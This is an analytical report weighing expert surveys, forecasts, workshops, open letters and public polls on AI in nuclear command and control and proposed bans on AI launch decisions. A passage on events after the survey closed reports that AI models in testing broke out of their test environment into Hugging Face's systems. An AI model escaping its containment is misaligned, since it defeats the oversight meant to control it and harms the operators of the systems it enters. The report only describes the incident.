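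The meaning of the lower figures depends more on the question format. If respondents ticked red lines on a list, an empty box could mean that they opposed the red line, had doubts about it, or ticked only the few they thought most important. The 52% for mass surveillance would then be a minimum level of support for that red line, and would not show that the other 48% want AI in mass surveillance. If respondents rated each statement, 52% would be better evidence of an even split, although it would still not separate opponents from the unsure.

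IST showed everyone the options in the same order, which could also have affected the results. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that people may favor options near the top. If the nuclear items came first, that may explain part of their 40-point lead over lethal autonomy, but hardly all of it. The order of the sections may matter too. The section before the one on warfare covered general AI risks and forecasts, apparently including the chance of losing control of AI. If respondents took the survey in order, many had just been thinking about catastrophe when they reached the red lines.

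The interviews may also have biased the results, because people may give more respectable answers to a person than to a web form. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues think this is unlikely to have changed the overall results. Even if all 16 interviewees had endorsed every red line only to please the interviewer, removing them would leave the nuclear-use figure at 96% (91 of 95 people). The mass surveillance figure would fall from 52% to 44%. That assumption is extreme, but it shows that the results for the most widely endorsed red lines are much less sensitive to this bias than those for the least endorsed.

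### The 42 people who answered the nuclear questions

Forty-two respondents also answered an optional set of questions on nuclear weapons. In its press release, IST calls them nuclear and CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) experts. That is generous, because only 15% of the sample, or 17 people at most, named CBRN as an area of expertise. At least 25 of the 42 therefore came from other fields. The report's description, "mostly defense and CBRN experts", is more accurate. Some of the defense specialists may know nuclear command very well, since that category included command and control.

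IST asked the group about integrating current and near-term AI into NC3. The answers divide as follows:

- 29% (12 people) found it very concerning, with risks that clearly outweigh the benefits.
- 21% (9 people) found it somewhat concerning, with risks that outweigh the benefits.
- 29% (12 people) were neutral or had mixed views.
- 21% (9 people) were positive.

Exactly half thought the risks were greater than the benefits. The group was so small that the figure would have fallen to 43% if three people had answered "neutral" instead of "somewhat concerning." The question also covered all uses of AI in NC3 together, so respondents who favored AI for spotting faulty sensors but opposed it for choosing targets had to give one answer for both.

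Only about four people in the whole sample did not endorse human decisions on nuclear use. Even if all four were among the 21 who were neutral or positive about AI in NC3, at least 17 people endorsed human decisions but did not regard AI in NC3 as a net risk. They are a large minority of those who chose to answer the nuclear questions, and the headline figure of 96% support for human decisions tends to hide their combination of views.

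Another chart shows how far the group would trust current AI with different NC3 functions in a crisis. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that this trust is "limited to protective functions and collapses for command authority." This fits the pattern above, in which people distinguish between functions when a question lets them and object most strongly to AI near the launch decision.

#### The risks they ranked highest

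Each person picked three risks to nuclear weapons systems. Twenty-six people (62%) picked erroneous or ambiguous AI output, and the same number picked automation bias under time pressure. Limited transparency came next, at 52%. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues conclude that the group was more worried about flawed machine judgment and overreliance on it than about sabotage.

The first of these risks is an erroneous AI-assisted "recommendation" in the report's detailed finding, but an erroneous AI-assisted "strategic warning" in the summary at the start of the chapter. Warnings and recommendations come at different stages of a nuclear decision, and a ban on AI advice would cover bad recommendations but not false warnings like the one in Saltini's scenario. Without the original wording, readers cannot tell from the 62% which of the two uses worried people more.

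These fears are about decisions that people make. Automation bias only exists where a person is involved in the decision, so it would remain a problem under any pledge or bill that only requires a human to decide. A respondent who ranks it among the top three risks has a reason to want more than a ban on AI launch decisions, but could equally conclude that operators need better training or that the president needs more time.

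About 76% of the practitioners thought AI would affect deterrence or strategic stability, and 72% were at least moderately concerned that competition over AI in nuclear command, control and communications would intensify an arms race. Almost nobody thought the US government was prepared to manage AI in nuclear systems.

#### What they wanted from arms control

IST then asked how arms control should address AI in nuclear systems, and people could choose several answers. The most popular, at 72%, was confidence-building measures, which reduce suspicion between rivals without limiting weapons. IST's press release gives the example of sharing information about how AI is being integrated into NC3. Red lines or prohibitions on specific uses drew 62%, and using AI to help verify treaties drew 59%. Only 26% chose informal norms alone, and 5% thought AI should stay out of arms control.

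These five percentages are possible with 39 respondents but not with 42, because no whole number of people out of 42 rounds to 72%. This suggests that three people skipped the question, in which case 28 wanted confidence-building measures and 24 wanted red lines or prohibitions.

That second figure is the closest the survey comes to measuring support for a ban on nuclear AI, but it is weak evidence because it comes from 24 people and IST did not specify which uses the prohibitions would cover. "Red lines or prohibitions" also combines two things, since a government can declare a red line in a speech without signing anything. Respondents were again ticking items on a list, so the 15 who left this one unticked may not have opposed prohibitions. They may have doubted that anyone could verify them, or preferred a national law to a treaty.

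Information sharing was more popular than prohibition by four people, too small a gap to mean much. The two are compatible, and a state checking whether a rival is obeying a ban would need some of the information that confidence-building measures provide.

#### What they wrote

The open answers are more specific than the percentages but harder to count. IST used large language models to pick out recurring themes, and team members then read all the answers to check those themes. Answering was optional, so the themes come only from respondents who chose to write something.

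The paper reports that respondents almost unanimously insisted AI must not dominate nuclear decisions and should support human judgment. Several thought that rule-based programs, whose workings an operator can trace, might earn trust but that generative AI could not, because a large language model does not produce its answers from evidence and nobody has time to check them in a crisis. One respondent wrote that "AI is not monolithic", and others wanted to begin with low-risk functions. Specialists at the Federation of American Scientists' 2025 workshop drew much the same distinction between types of AI.

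They feared an accident most. They described faulty data leading to a launch, a false warning speeding up decisions in a crisis, and leaders trusting AI too much when it predicts an adversary's response. The last fear concerns the kind of system Peters recommends. Some worried less about the superpowers than about smaller nuclear states. A state that fears losing its weapons in a first strike might build an automated "dead hand" that then malfunctions. A ban in American law would not prevent that, which may help explain why arms control measures attracted so much support.

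The practitioners also saw benefits, mostly in verification. Some hoped that better AI monitoring would make it easier to ratify the treaty that bans nuclear tests. The main dispute was between those who would limit AI's role in decisions and those who wanted the national laboratories to expand their AI capabilities in all areas.

### What the 96% supports

The 96% figure is good evidence that experienced American practitioners endorse the norm. Only four of the 111 disagreed or abstained, and none of the problems with format and interviewing considered above overturns the result. The main remaining doubt is about the 239 or more people who did not take part, but there is little reason to think that many of them would reject the principle.

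The respondents' near-unanimity shows that the principle has strong support among people who might have to carry it out. It is unsurprising, though, partly because the principle had been official US policy since 2022 and most of the respondents had served in the US government.

The figure is not evidence of support for a particular law or treaty, because the statement did not mention a prohibition, a penalty, a definition of AI or a means of verification. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write at one point that majorities "backed bans" on the non-nuclear items, but their detailed results describe these as red lines that people agreed with or would propose. They also compare the 96% to the Senate committee's 2026 text on launch decisions. The principle is similar, but a respondent could agree with it and still think the committee had written a bad clause.

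IST did ask the whole sample about treaties, but on AI-enabled weapons in general. About 61% thought the United States should pursue arms control agreements on them, 10% were opposed and 17% were unsure. Most of the 14 people who chose "other" gave qualified support, with worries about enforcement or a preference for starting with non-binding norms. Support was 35 points lower than for the principle that humans should make decisions on nuclear use. The two questions cover different weapons, so the gap does not show how much support would drop in moving from a norm to a treaty. Still, it suggests that these practitioners do not automatically want a treaty for everything that worries them.

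Among the measures IST asked about for reducing catastrophic AI risks, respondents were least likely to rate international coordination as effective (44%) and most likely to rate testing and evaluation as effective. The report gives the figure for testing as 79% in one place and 74% in another, probably because one calculation left out people who answered "unsure".

The 96% who endorsed human decisions on nuclear use did not necessarily oppose AI decision support. When IST asked which national security functions could benefit most from AI, 73% chose intelligence analysis and early warning, second only to cybersecurity. That question was not limited to nuclear warning. Still, at least 69% of the sample must have both chosen that function and endorsed human decisions on nuclear use. McGuire also holds both views.

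The foreword to the survey report makes the same distinction. Shanahan and Reiner write that launch decisions "have remained walled off from AI as a matter of policy" while AI spreads through the sensing, warning and decision-support layers of NC3. This goes further than Shanahan's own assessment a year earlier. If the foreword is right, 96% want to protect the part of nuclear command where AI is not being used, and the survey provides much less evidence about the parts where it is.

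The median respondent put the chance of AI operating outside human control within ten years at 33%. IST's press release misreported this as 33% of respondents expecting it to happen. Summaries could easily misreport the 96% figure too, as "96% of experts support a ban."

### What became public after the survey closed

IST stopped collecting answers on July 15, 2026. Six days later, OpenAI disclosed that AI models it was testing had broken out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) mentioned the breach on July 27. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues list several similar disclosures over the following weeks, including ones by the AI company Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. Tkeshelashvili said in the press release that she was sure the incidents would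 have influenced the results.

They could hardly have raised the 96%. Any effect would more likely have appeared in the answers on integrating AI into NC3, where 12 people were neutral, or on the red lines with less support. The direction of any effect is also uncertain, because an AI system escaping its limits might lead a person to want a wider ban or to want better AI to defend nuclear networks against such attacks. The survey period was eventful in any case. For example, Anthropic released its Claude Mythos 5 model on June 9. IST has not reported whether people who answered late differed from those who answered early.

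Another incident is closer to the nuclear group's main fears. In September, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) described an intelligence report that had circulated in the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. It identified a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. According to The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* (2026), someone had produced the report with the help of a chatbot, which misidentified the cargo. Troops were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air when officials discovered the mistake.

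Some of the 111 may have known about this from their work, but the public did not. No nuclear launch was at issue, and people made every decision, including the one to stop. IST's seven red lines, except perhaps the one on mass surveillance, all concern AI acting or deciding without a human, and none would have kept the chatbot's error out of the report.

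## Other expert evidence from forecasts, workshops and open letters

Claims that "experts agree" about AI and nuclear weapons can rest on surveys, forecasts, workshop summaries or signed open letters. All four are evidence, but only surveys are designed to measure how many people in a group hold an opinion.

| Kind of evidence | Who takes part | What happens to disagreement | What a reader can count |
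|---|---|---|---|
| Survey with fixed questions | People the researchers invite who choose to answer | Appears as the share giving other answers | Answers to each question |
| Forecasting exercise | Forecasters with a good track record | Mostly disappears into a median | Probabilities and, later, whether the event happened |
| Workshop or exercise summary | People the organizers invite | Appears if the writers choose to mention it | People in the room, but not opinions unless they voted |
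| Signed appeal | Supporters whom the organizers reach | Absent, because people who disagree don't sign | Signatures |

### Surveys of nuclear and regional specialists

Researchers surveyed experts on AI and nuclear risk several years before IST's 2026 survey. Onderco and Zutt's *Emerging technology and nuclear security* (2021) drew on a survey of 85 experts and interviews with 14 decision-makers. It concluded that new technologies increase nuclear risk but could also create opportunities for disarmament. VCDNP's *Emerging Technology and Nuclear Security* (2020), a summary of a talk the two researchers gave at a Vienna research center, reports that the vast majority of respondents considered AI, cyber capabilities and hypersonic weapons destabilizing, and that respondents ranked hypersonic weapons as the most disruptive.

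VCDNP says the survey covered 427 experts, but the article gives the figure as 85. Perhaps the researchers invited 427 people and 85 replied, a response rate of 20%, but that is a guess. The difference matters because "most of 427 experts" sounds much more convincing than "most of 85." Jaeck, in a later paper inspired by the researchers' article, says the experts came primarily from the West.

Onderco and Zutt suggested that arms control for AI might do better to focus on how states behave, because inspectors can count missiles but not AI systems. A ban on letting AI make launch decisions would be a rule about behavior, but it would be hard to verify for the same reason.

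Two later surveys reached people outside the West. Repussard (2024), in *Perceptions of Emerging & Disruptive Technologies on Crisis Prevention & Management*, asked how 11 technologies would affect crises between India and Pakistan. The London think tank BASIC invited 109 specialists and 44 replied, of whom 20 were Pakistani, 13 were Indian and 11 were from other regions. They scored each technology from 1 (highly negative) to 7 (highly positive).

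The item closest to nuclear command was AI for military command, communications, intelligence and surveillance in general. For crisis prevention, it averaged 4.0 among Indians, 4.0 among Pakistanis and 3.8 among the other specialists, which is almost exactly neutral. AI for information warfare scored between 2.5 and 2.8. Like the practitioners in IST's survey, these specialists evidently judged AI differently depending on its use.

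An average score of 4.0, though, could mean that nearly everyone was indifferent, or that enthusiastic and alarmed respondents canceled each other out. Repussard also acknowledges selection bias, since BASIC or its contacts already knew many of the respondents.

The Asia-Pacific Leadership Network (APLN) surveyed its own members between January and March 2026, and 46 of about 150 gave valid responses. The respondents came from at least 15 countries and included former heads of government, ambassadors and generals. About 70% (32 people) rated the impact of AI in military decision-making as negative or very negative, but 91% (42 people) gave those ratings to cyber capabilities aimed at nuclear command and control. For cyber, 52% chose "very negative", against 26% for AI.

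APLN asked about impact, so its results don't show what the people most worried about hacking would want done about AI. Some might want it kept out of NC3 because every new piece of software gives an attacker another way in, and others might want it there to detect intruders.

We found no expert survey, in the United States or elsewhere, that asks whether governments should ban AI from nuclear decisions. The closest is IST's item on "red lines or prohibitions", which went to about 40 people. Such a survey may exist for AI researchers or international relations scholars, since none of these studies covered either group as a profession. Experiments on British members of parliament tested how credible AI-backed nuclear threats seem, not whether the members support a ban.

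### What forecasters expected

In a forecasting exercise, participants estimate how likely an event is, and organizers choose them for their past accuracy. *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (Wehsener, Walker and colleagues, 2022) reports the results of a joint project by IST and the forecasting platform Metaculus. The forecasters ranked in the top 2% on the platform and had varied backgrounds. Nuclear and policy specialists informed their predictions, but the forecasters made the estimates themselves.

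The median Metaculus forecast was a 20% chance that the United States would build a neural network into its NC3 by January 1, 2028, and a 15% chance that China would. Metaculus would count a network only if it was an essential component of a listed function, such as target selection, trajectory planning or resisting jamming, and if credible public reporting confirmed it by January 1, 2038. The figures therefore aren't evidence that experts thought integration unlikely.

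One forecaster's reasoning shows how much the second condition matters. This person put the chance of American integration at 60% and the chance of the public finding out at 35%:

$$0.60 \times 0.35 = 0.21$$

For China the figures were 70% and 15%:

$$0.70 \times 0.15 = 0.105$$

So this forecaster thought that both countries would probably do it and that China was more likely to, yet gave answers of about 21% and 11%. The forecasters as a group also thought China was more likely to integrate neural networks, although its published figure is lower. The 20% and 15% are forecasts of what the public will learn, so secrecy lowers them.

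Unlike opinions, forecasts can be checked against events, but that won't help much here because a single 20% forecast is compatible with either outcome and the deadline for public confirmation is more than a decade away. The STRATCOM commander said in March 2026 that AI was integral to the command's mission, but that would not settle the question either, since the commander did not identify a neural network in any of the listed functions.

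A forecast also doesn't show what the forecaster wants. Someone who thinks integration is almost certain might, for that reason, want a ban urgently or consider one hopeless.

### What people said in closed rooms

Workshops bring out people's reasons better than surveys do, because participants can ask what a question means and change their minds, but workshops are much worse at showing how many people hold a view.

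#### An exercise with fictional countries

*AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) describes an IST project for the State Department that combined discussions, two workshops and a tabletop exercise. Participants included AI researchers and senior officials from the State Department, the Pentagon and the White House science office. They met under the Chatham House rule, which allows people to repeat what they heard but not to reveal who said it.

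In the exercise, players advised a leader during a crisis among four fictional countries. The scenario added AI to the nuclear system in stages, starting with an initial integration, then fused data streams, decision support and targeting. Meanwhile, the adversary matched these capabilities and attacked the decision-support system.

Players tended to discount what the AI told them and trusted human sources more. This is close to the opposite of automation bias, which 26 of IST's nuclear respondents later ranked among their top three risks. Both could be true, since players in a discussion exercise may doubt a machine that they would defer to with eight minutes left to decide. Wehsener and colleagues did not measure the gap in trust, and they expected very different results from decision-makers with little technical background.

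The players also distinguished between tools that a ban on AI advice might treat alike. They found an algorithm for limiting casualties fairly unproblematic, but one that analyzed escalation risk was far more controversial. Many were wary of the AI systems but still willing to leave them on in a crisis, partly to see how well they performed. Some would test a system in a crisis but not rely on it.

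The appendix to this study contains twelve "confidence building measures scales". Participants proposed the measures, and Wehsener and colleagues then arranged them by how much effort and international cooperation each would take. On the scale for human involvement, for example, the easiest measure is an official stating that every AI system related to nuclear launch will have a human in the loop, and the hardest is a multilateral agreement requiring this for certain NC3 systems. The scales don't show how many participants wanted each measure.

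#### Two meetings in Washington

After its 2025 workshop, the Federation of American Scientists recommended putting the most sensitive parts of NC3, such as launch authority, off limits to AI. That is close to a launch-decision ban. But the Federation drew its recommendations from the discussion "and subsequent analysis" and did not report a vote, so it is unclear how many of the 30 participants would have backed this one.

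The summary reports that some participants with government experience argued that people in nuclear command avoid risks, so it was logical to assume that most of them would see adding AI as a net negative. Other participants replied that leaders often accept AI more readily than the people below them. The passage records what some participants assumed about other people's views, though it could be misread as evidence of a "consensus" among nuclear professionals.

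More than 60 people attended a second meeting on February 10, 2026, where Senator Markey, the sponsor of the 2023 launch bill, spoke. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists as its first policy option that the United States should continue to emphasize that AI may not exercise nuclear launch authority. The Federation adds that its options "do not imply endorsement by any individual participant" and that participants reached no single view on whether AI would make the nuclear domain safer or more dangerous.

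Participants did agree on some points, according to the same summary. As in 2025, they placed decision support among the riskiest uses. They were skeptical that anyone could copy the nuclear nonproliferation system for AI, and preferred smaller steps. They also wanted AI companies to adopt their own red lines against the use of their systems in launch authority, which would restrict such uses without legislation.

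The Future of Life Institute funded both meetings and supported the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues. Its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, wrote a background paper on automation bias for the 2025 workshop. The three projects share a funder and may well share some participants, so they are not three independent confirmations of the same conclusion. These ties don't make the results wrong, and the Federation reported some opinions that weigh against a sweeping ban.

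#### Five governments, seen through experts

*AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (Saltini, 2023) compared the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear-weapon states. The European Leadership Network commissioned reviews of the literature from China, France, Russia and Britain, and the reviewers discussed the results at a workshop. Experts from all five states attended a second workshop, which included two tabletop exercises in which participants believed that an adversary had put AI into its nuclear command, control and communications or was using AI-enhanced tools.

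Saltini concluded that all five states stress human oversight of nuclear decisions, though she could not tell how far they mean the same thing by it. All five also see value in AI for early detection and decision support. These findings depend heavily on what specialists could infer about governments that publish little, and the views of a Russian expert at a workshop, for example, cannot be assumed to match those of the Russian government.

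The project lists her proposed moratorium on high-risk AI in NC3 among its "core findings", but it is a recommendation. Elsewhere in the study, she describes specialists as divided over whether advanced AI is suitable for these systems. Some think its unpredictability rules it out, while others see strategic benefits along with substantial risks. She does not say how many specialists hold each view.

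The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit, interviewed 32 specialists for *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*. The study grew out of a worry among NTI's scientific advisers that keeping a human in the loop may be necessary but not sufficient, because AI can corrupt the information that the human relies on. That worry is a reason to want more than a ban on AI making launch decisions, but it prompted the interviews and was not a finding from them.

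### What the signatories of two appeals endorsed

On July 13, 2026, the scientists' organization Pugwash brought 20 specialists to Rome for a one-day workshop on AI and nuclear weapons. Its report, *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons* (2026), warns readers not to treat it as a consensus statement. A much larger gathering opened the next day at Castel Gandolfo, outside Rome, and ended with a signed declaration.

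Participants in the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War called for, among other things, a treaty "prohibiting the reckless integration of artificial intelligence into nuclear command, control, and launch systems", as quoted in Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*. The stated purpose was to maintain meaningful human control. IPPNW, a physicians' antinuclear federation, initiated the assembly with a group of Nobel laureates, and the Vatican hosted it, according to IPPNW's *Global Nobel Laureates Call for the Abolition of Nuclear Weapons* (2026).

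This statement comes closest to supporting a ban of all the expert statements here, since it mentions both a treaty and a prohibition. Its scope depends on what "reckless" means. Both someone who welcomes carefully tested AI in early warning and someone who thinks any neural network in NC3 is reckless could sign it. The signatories agree that governments should prohibit something, but they may disagree about nearly every actual system.

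Reports also differ about who signed. Interaksyon's *Echoing Pope Leo XIV, experts sign Rome declaration* (2026), a Philippine news story, reports more than 200 signatories. CADE's *Nobel laureates sign Rome Declaration on nuclear weapons and AI* (2026) reports that "more than 200" people from research institutions, religious organizations and public life attended the assembly. Everyone present may have signed, or a reporter may have reported the attendance figure as a signature count. A note in British Pugwash's posted copy of Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Rome Declaration* (2026) describes the text as "adopted by the participants", which need not mean that each of them signed.

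At least two versions of the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (2026) are in circulation. The version published by The Elders, a group of former world leaders, asks nuclear-armed states to diminish the role of nuclear weapons and make first use less likely. The version hosted by the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* also asks them to "strengthen strategic stability", a phrase that would matter to some supporters of nuclear deterrence and some supporters of abolition.

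The Global Call for AI Red Lines is broader. Campaigners launched it on September 22, 2025, during the UN General Assembly. Its signatories urged governments to reach an international agreement on red lines for AI, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026, according to the campaign's website. The organizers emphasize that signatories come from a range of fields, from AI science to economics, human rights and diplomacy (Global Call for AI Red Lines, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement*, 2025).

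That central demand does not mention nuclear weapons. Jackson (2025), in *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It's Too Late*, lists a ban on using AI to launch nuclear weapons as one example of what the signatories had in mind. Wikipedia's *Global call for AI red lines* gives other examples, including bioweapon design and mass surveillance, and notes that the call only suggests red lines without specifying which to set. Most of the signatories would probably support a nuclear red line, but they signed only a demand that governments agree on some red lines.

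NTI's signed appeal, *Support for Space Security and Stability*, warns that AI in attack warning and decision-making could make nuclear use more likely. It asks nuclear-armed states to strengthen their safeguards against mistaken or unauthorized use, but does not ask for any prohibition.

### Why 200 signatures are not a percentage

A list of signatures doesn't show what percentage of the people approached signed. For example, 200 signatures could come from 80% of 250 people or 10% of 2,000.

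Most of the people invited to IST's 2026 survey did not complete it either, but the number of invitations is known, so we can calculate limits on support. IST sent 350 invitations, and 107 people endorsed human decisions on nuclear use. If all 239 people who did not complete the survey would have rejected the principle, support among those invited would be 31% (107 of 350). If all of them would have accepted it, support would be 99% (346 of 350). This range assumes that IST sent no other invitations. The same calculation is impossible for an appeal with an unknown number of invitations.

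Even if we knew how many people the organizers approached, the signatures would not measure support for a ban on AI launch decisions, because people can decline to sign for other reasons. The Rome signatories also called for the elimination of nuclear weapons and an end to launch-on-warning postures. The list therefore leaves out some people who support a ban but believe in nuclear deterrence, and it may include abolitionists who care little about AI.

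It is also unclear whose opinion the percentage would describe. The signatories of the Global Call include politicians and Nobel laureates, many of whom have presumably never worked on a warning system. Counting only nuclear specialists would require defining the term and estimating how many there are in the world. Adding the two appeals together to get "400 experts" would also count anyone who signed both twice.

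## What polls have asked the public

No known public poll asks whether governments should ban AI from nuclear decisions, or even whether a person should have the final say over a launch. A search of polls on AI or nuclear weapons from American universities, think tanks and commercial firms found none. Polls in Japan, South Korea, China and continental Europe are harder to trace, so pollsters there may have asked one of these questions.

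Pollsters have asked who should control a nuclear launch, but those questions didn't mention AI. They have also asked how armies should be allowed to use AI, but those questions didn't mention nuclear weapons. Using these polls to support a ban on AI in nuclear decisions therefore requires an inference, and some of the questions support that inference much better than others.

### Polls that touch both subjects

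One poll on military AI mentions nuclear weapons as a comparison. The AI Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Voters Want Rules on Deep Fakes* reports that 60% of American voters thought military AI should be regulated internationally "in a similar way that nuclear weapons are". The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for guardrails on AI, commissioned the survey from YouGov. The figure seems to come from the online poll of 1,001 voters on July 18–21, 2023, that the institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI* (2023) describes.

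A voter who agreed may have been thinking of drones and may have had no opinion about nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The comparison doesn't imply a ban either, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes five states as nuclear-weapon states.

The institute's later polls were less directly about nuclear decisions. In June 2024, 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred a careful, controlled approach to AI over racing to be first, according to TIME, but the dangers in that question were terrorists and foreign adversaries using American AI tools. In June 2026 the institute gave 1,007 likely voters a series of forced choices. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reports that voters preferred required safeguards both to no regulation and to a ban on the most powerful systems. The question defined extreme risks as AI creating bioweapons or evading human control.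 Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about assuming a ban would be popular, because many people who accept one when it is the only remedy offered may prefer strict rules when they have the choice.

Some questionnaires cover both AI and nuclear weapons without linking them. YouGov (2026) polled 1,559 American adult citizens for The Economist on July 25–27. In one question, 73% said they did not trust AI to make ethical decisions and 11% said they did. In other questions, large majorities were concerned about Iran and North Korea having nuclear weapons. The published summary does not connect the two subjects.

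Surveys outside the United States have the same gap. British Pugwash's *2023 UK Public Opinion Survey on Nuclear Weapons* (2023) describes seven questions that the polling company Savanta asked British adults, none of them about AI. The topics included the war in Ukraine, the limit on British warheads and the treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons. A 2023 UK government survey in several countries, including Japan, covered the risks of AI. In nearly every country, more than half of respondents worried about cyberattacks, biological weapons and humans losing control of AI, but the survey did not list nuclear launch among the risks.

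Researchers have run experiments that asked the British public and members of parliament about automated nuclear launch. In War on the Rocks, they describe a type of crisis in which Russia invades a NATO member and threatens to use nuclear weapons if the alliance intervenes. This threat is hard to believe because carrying it out would be suicidal. It becomes more believable if a computer will carry it out, because the leader has less chance to back down. The experiments supported this reasoning.

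The results don't measure support for a ban, because a participant could find the automated threat more credible and want a ban for that reason.

Another result suggests more tolerance of AI. The Heartland Institute, a conservative think tank, and the pollster Rasmussen Reports found that 35% of Americans aged 18 to 39 favored AI controlling the world's largest militaries to reduce war deaths, according to *Four in Ten Young Adults Open to AI-Controlled Government, Survey Finds*, a news item from the radio station 660 AM The Answer. The largest militaries include nuclear-armed ones, so the question taken literally covered nuclear weapons too, though probably few respondents read it that way. The question also included a benefit, fewer deaths, but no cost. The result is weak evidence, but it suggests that a sizable minority of younger adults would not object on principle.

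### Who should control a launch

On October 30, 2025, YouGov's *Do you think the president should or should not have unchecked power* (2025) asked 3,235 American adults about presidential power over nuclear weapons. Of these, 24% said the president should have unchecked power, 56% said the president should not, and 20% gave neither answer. Among those who gave one of the two answers, 70% were opposed.

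Other polls with milder wording also find unease. In *Most Americans Are Uncomfortable with Policy of Nuclear Sole Authority*, El Baz reports that 61% of respondents in a 2023 poll by the Chicago Council and the Carnegie Corporation of New York were uneasy that only the president can authorize nuclear use. Most still wanted the president to have a great deal or a fair amount of influence over nuclear weapons policy, and even more wanted the same for military leaders.

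In YouGov's *Most Democrats and one-third of Republicans think it's likely the U.S. will get into a nuclear war*, 63% of Democrats but only 25% of Republicans thought nuclear use should always require approval from Congress. Part of that gap may reflect who was president at the time.

The University of Maryland's *Survey on Nuclear Weapons Policy* (2019) asked 2,264 registered voters, between January 7 and February 1, about a bill that would have required Congress to declare war before a president could order the first use of nuclear weapons. Two-thirds supported it, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Most Americans want to curb the president's power to launch nuclear attacks* (2019). This counts as support for a legal ban, but the ban would have applied to a president acting alone rather than to AI.

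These figures don't belong in the case against AI in nuclear command, because the questions on presidential power are about which person decides on a launch and who can stop that person. A rule that a human must decide doesn't address either issue. The Biden–Xi pledge, for example, would allow a president to order a nuclear attack against the advice of everyone on the emergency conference, and it doesn't require Congress to approve first use.

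The reverse inference also fails. If a poll found that 90% of Americans want a human to make the launch decision, it would not show that they trust the current president, or any president, to make it alone. Some might want a human only if that human has to persuade others first. Someone who fears an impulsive president might also welcome software that checked whether an order made sense and delayed it if it did not, which a total ban on AI in NC3 would rule out.

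The time available limits how many people can take part in a launch decision. Congress could vote before a deliberate first strike in a war that has lasted weeks, the case the 2019 question covered. It could not vote in time after a warning of incoming missiles. Voters who want several people to share the decision then have to accept that the country may not be able to respond before the warheads land.

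### Nine countries rate six military uses of AI

The most detailed recent evidence on military AI comes from *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), for which Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries between January 28 and March 2, 2026. Four of the nine (China, France, Britain and the United States) have nuclear weapons. The survey did not include the other nuclear-armed states, which are Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

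Ipsos recruited respondents from an online panel, using quotas to match each country's internet-using adults by gender, age and region. It excluded 1,388 people who rushed through the survey or gave suspiciously uniform answers, and another 241 who failed attention checks.

Each person rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). None of the six mentions nuclear weapons. Half involve lethal force and half do not, and within each half Jungherr and colleagues meant the uses to run from advice to full autonomy:

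- AI analyzes satellite images to find enemy supply routes.
- AI recommends safe evacuation routes from current combat information.
- AI controls drones that disrupt enemy communications.
- AI identifies potential targets for future air strikes.
- AI suggests attack options during combat, using real-time data.
- An AI-controlled defense system detects and destroys enemy units "without human intervention".

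The table gives the average ratings, with countries ordered by their support for the last item. The bottom row is a simple average of the nine countries.

| Country | Satellite images | Evacuation routes | Jamming drones | Air-strike targets | Attack options | Automatic defense system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 5.08 | 4.94 | 4.71 | 4.67 | 4.45 | 3.89 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 5.10 | 4.91 | 4.92 | 4.80 | 4.15 |
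| Finland | 5.04 | 5.02 | 4.98 | 4.93 | 4.58 | 4.22 |
| United States | 5.22 | 5.15 | 4.99 | 4.85 | 4.83 | 4.31 |
| France | 5.39 | 5.08 | 5.06 | 5.03 | 4.93 | 4.42 |
| Italy | 5.19 | 5.10 | 5.14 | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.65 |
| Spain | 5.30 | 5.20 | 5.21 | 5.22 | 5.12 | 4.87 |
| China | 5.50 | 5.47 | 5.52 | 5.41 | 5.40 | 4.98 |
| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.33 | 5.36 | 5.38 | 5.28 | 5.06 |
| Average | 5.27 | 5.15 | 5.10 | 5.05 | 4.92 | 4.51 |

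People in every country liked the automatic system least, though the drop is not very large. Only in Britain does the rating fall below 4, the middle of the scale from 1 to 7. (Jungherr and colleagues mistakenly give the midpoint as 3.5 in one place.) On average, these publics leaned toward accepting all six uses.

The averages don't show how divided people were. For the automatic system, the standard deviation, a measure of how far answers scatter around the average, was 1.97 in the United States and 1.94 in Britain. It would have been 2.0 if respondents had spread themselves evenly over all seven answers. The American average of 4.31 therefore reflects answers scattered across the whole scale, with many people firmly on each side. The ratings can't be turned into percentages for and against.

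The wording of the six uses may also explain some of the drop. Only the last one states that no human intervenes. Jungherr and colleagues class the evacuation routes and the attack options as human-in-the-loop uses, but neither description mentions human approval, so respondents had to infer it. The automatic system is also defensive, and Jungherr and colleagues expect that an offensive version would have met stronger opposition on principle.

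#### A principle and a system

The same survey asked people whether machines should "never be allowed to make decisions about life and death" without human control. Agreement averaged 6.05 out of 7 in the United States and above 6 in every other country except Taiwan (5.71) and China (5.49).

Yet the Americans who agreed so strongly with that principle also gave an average rating of 4.31 to a system that destroys enemy units with no human involved. If everyone had applied the principle strictly, the average would have been close to 1. Some may have thought a defensive system followed rules that people had already set, or pictured "enemy units" as vehicles more than soldiers. Others may not have connected the two questions.

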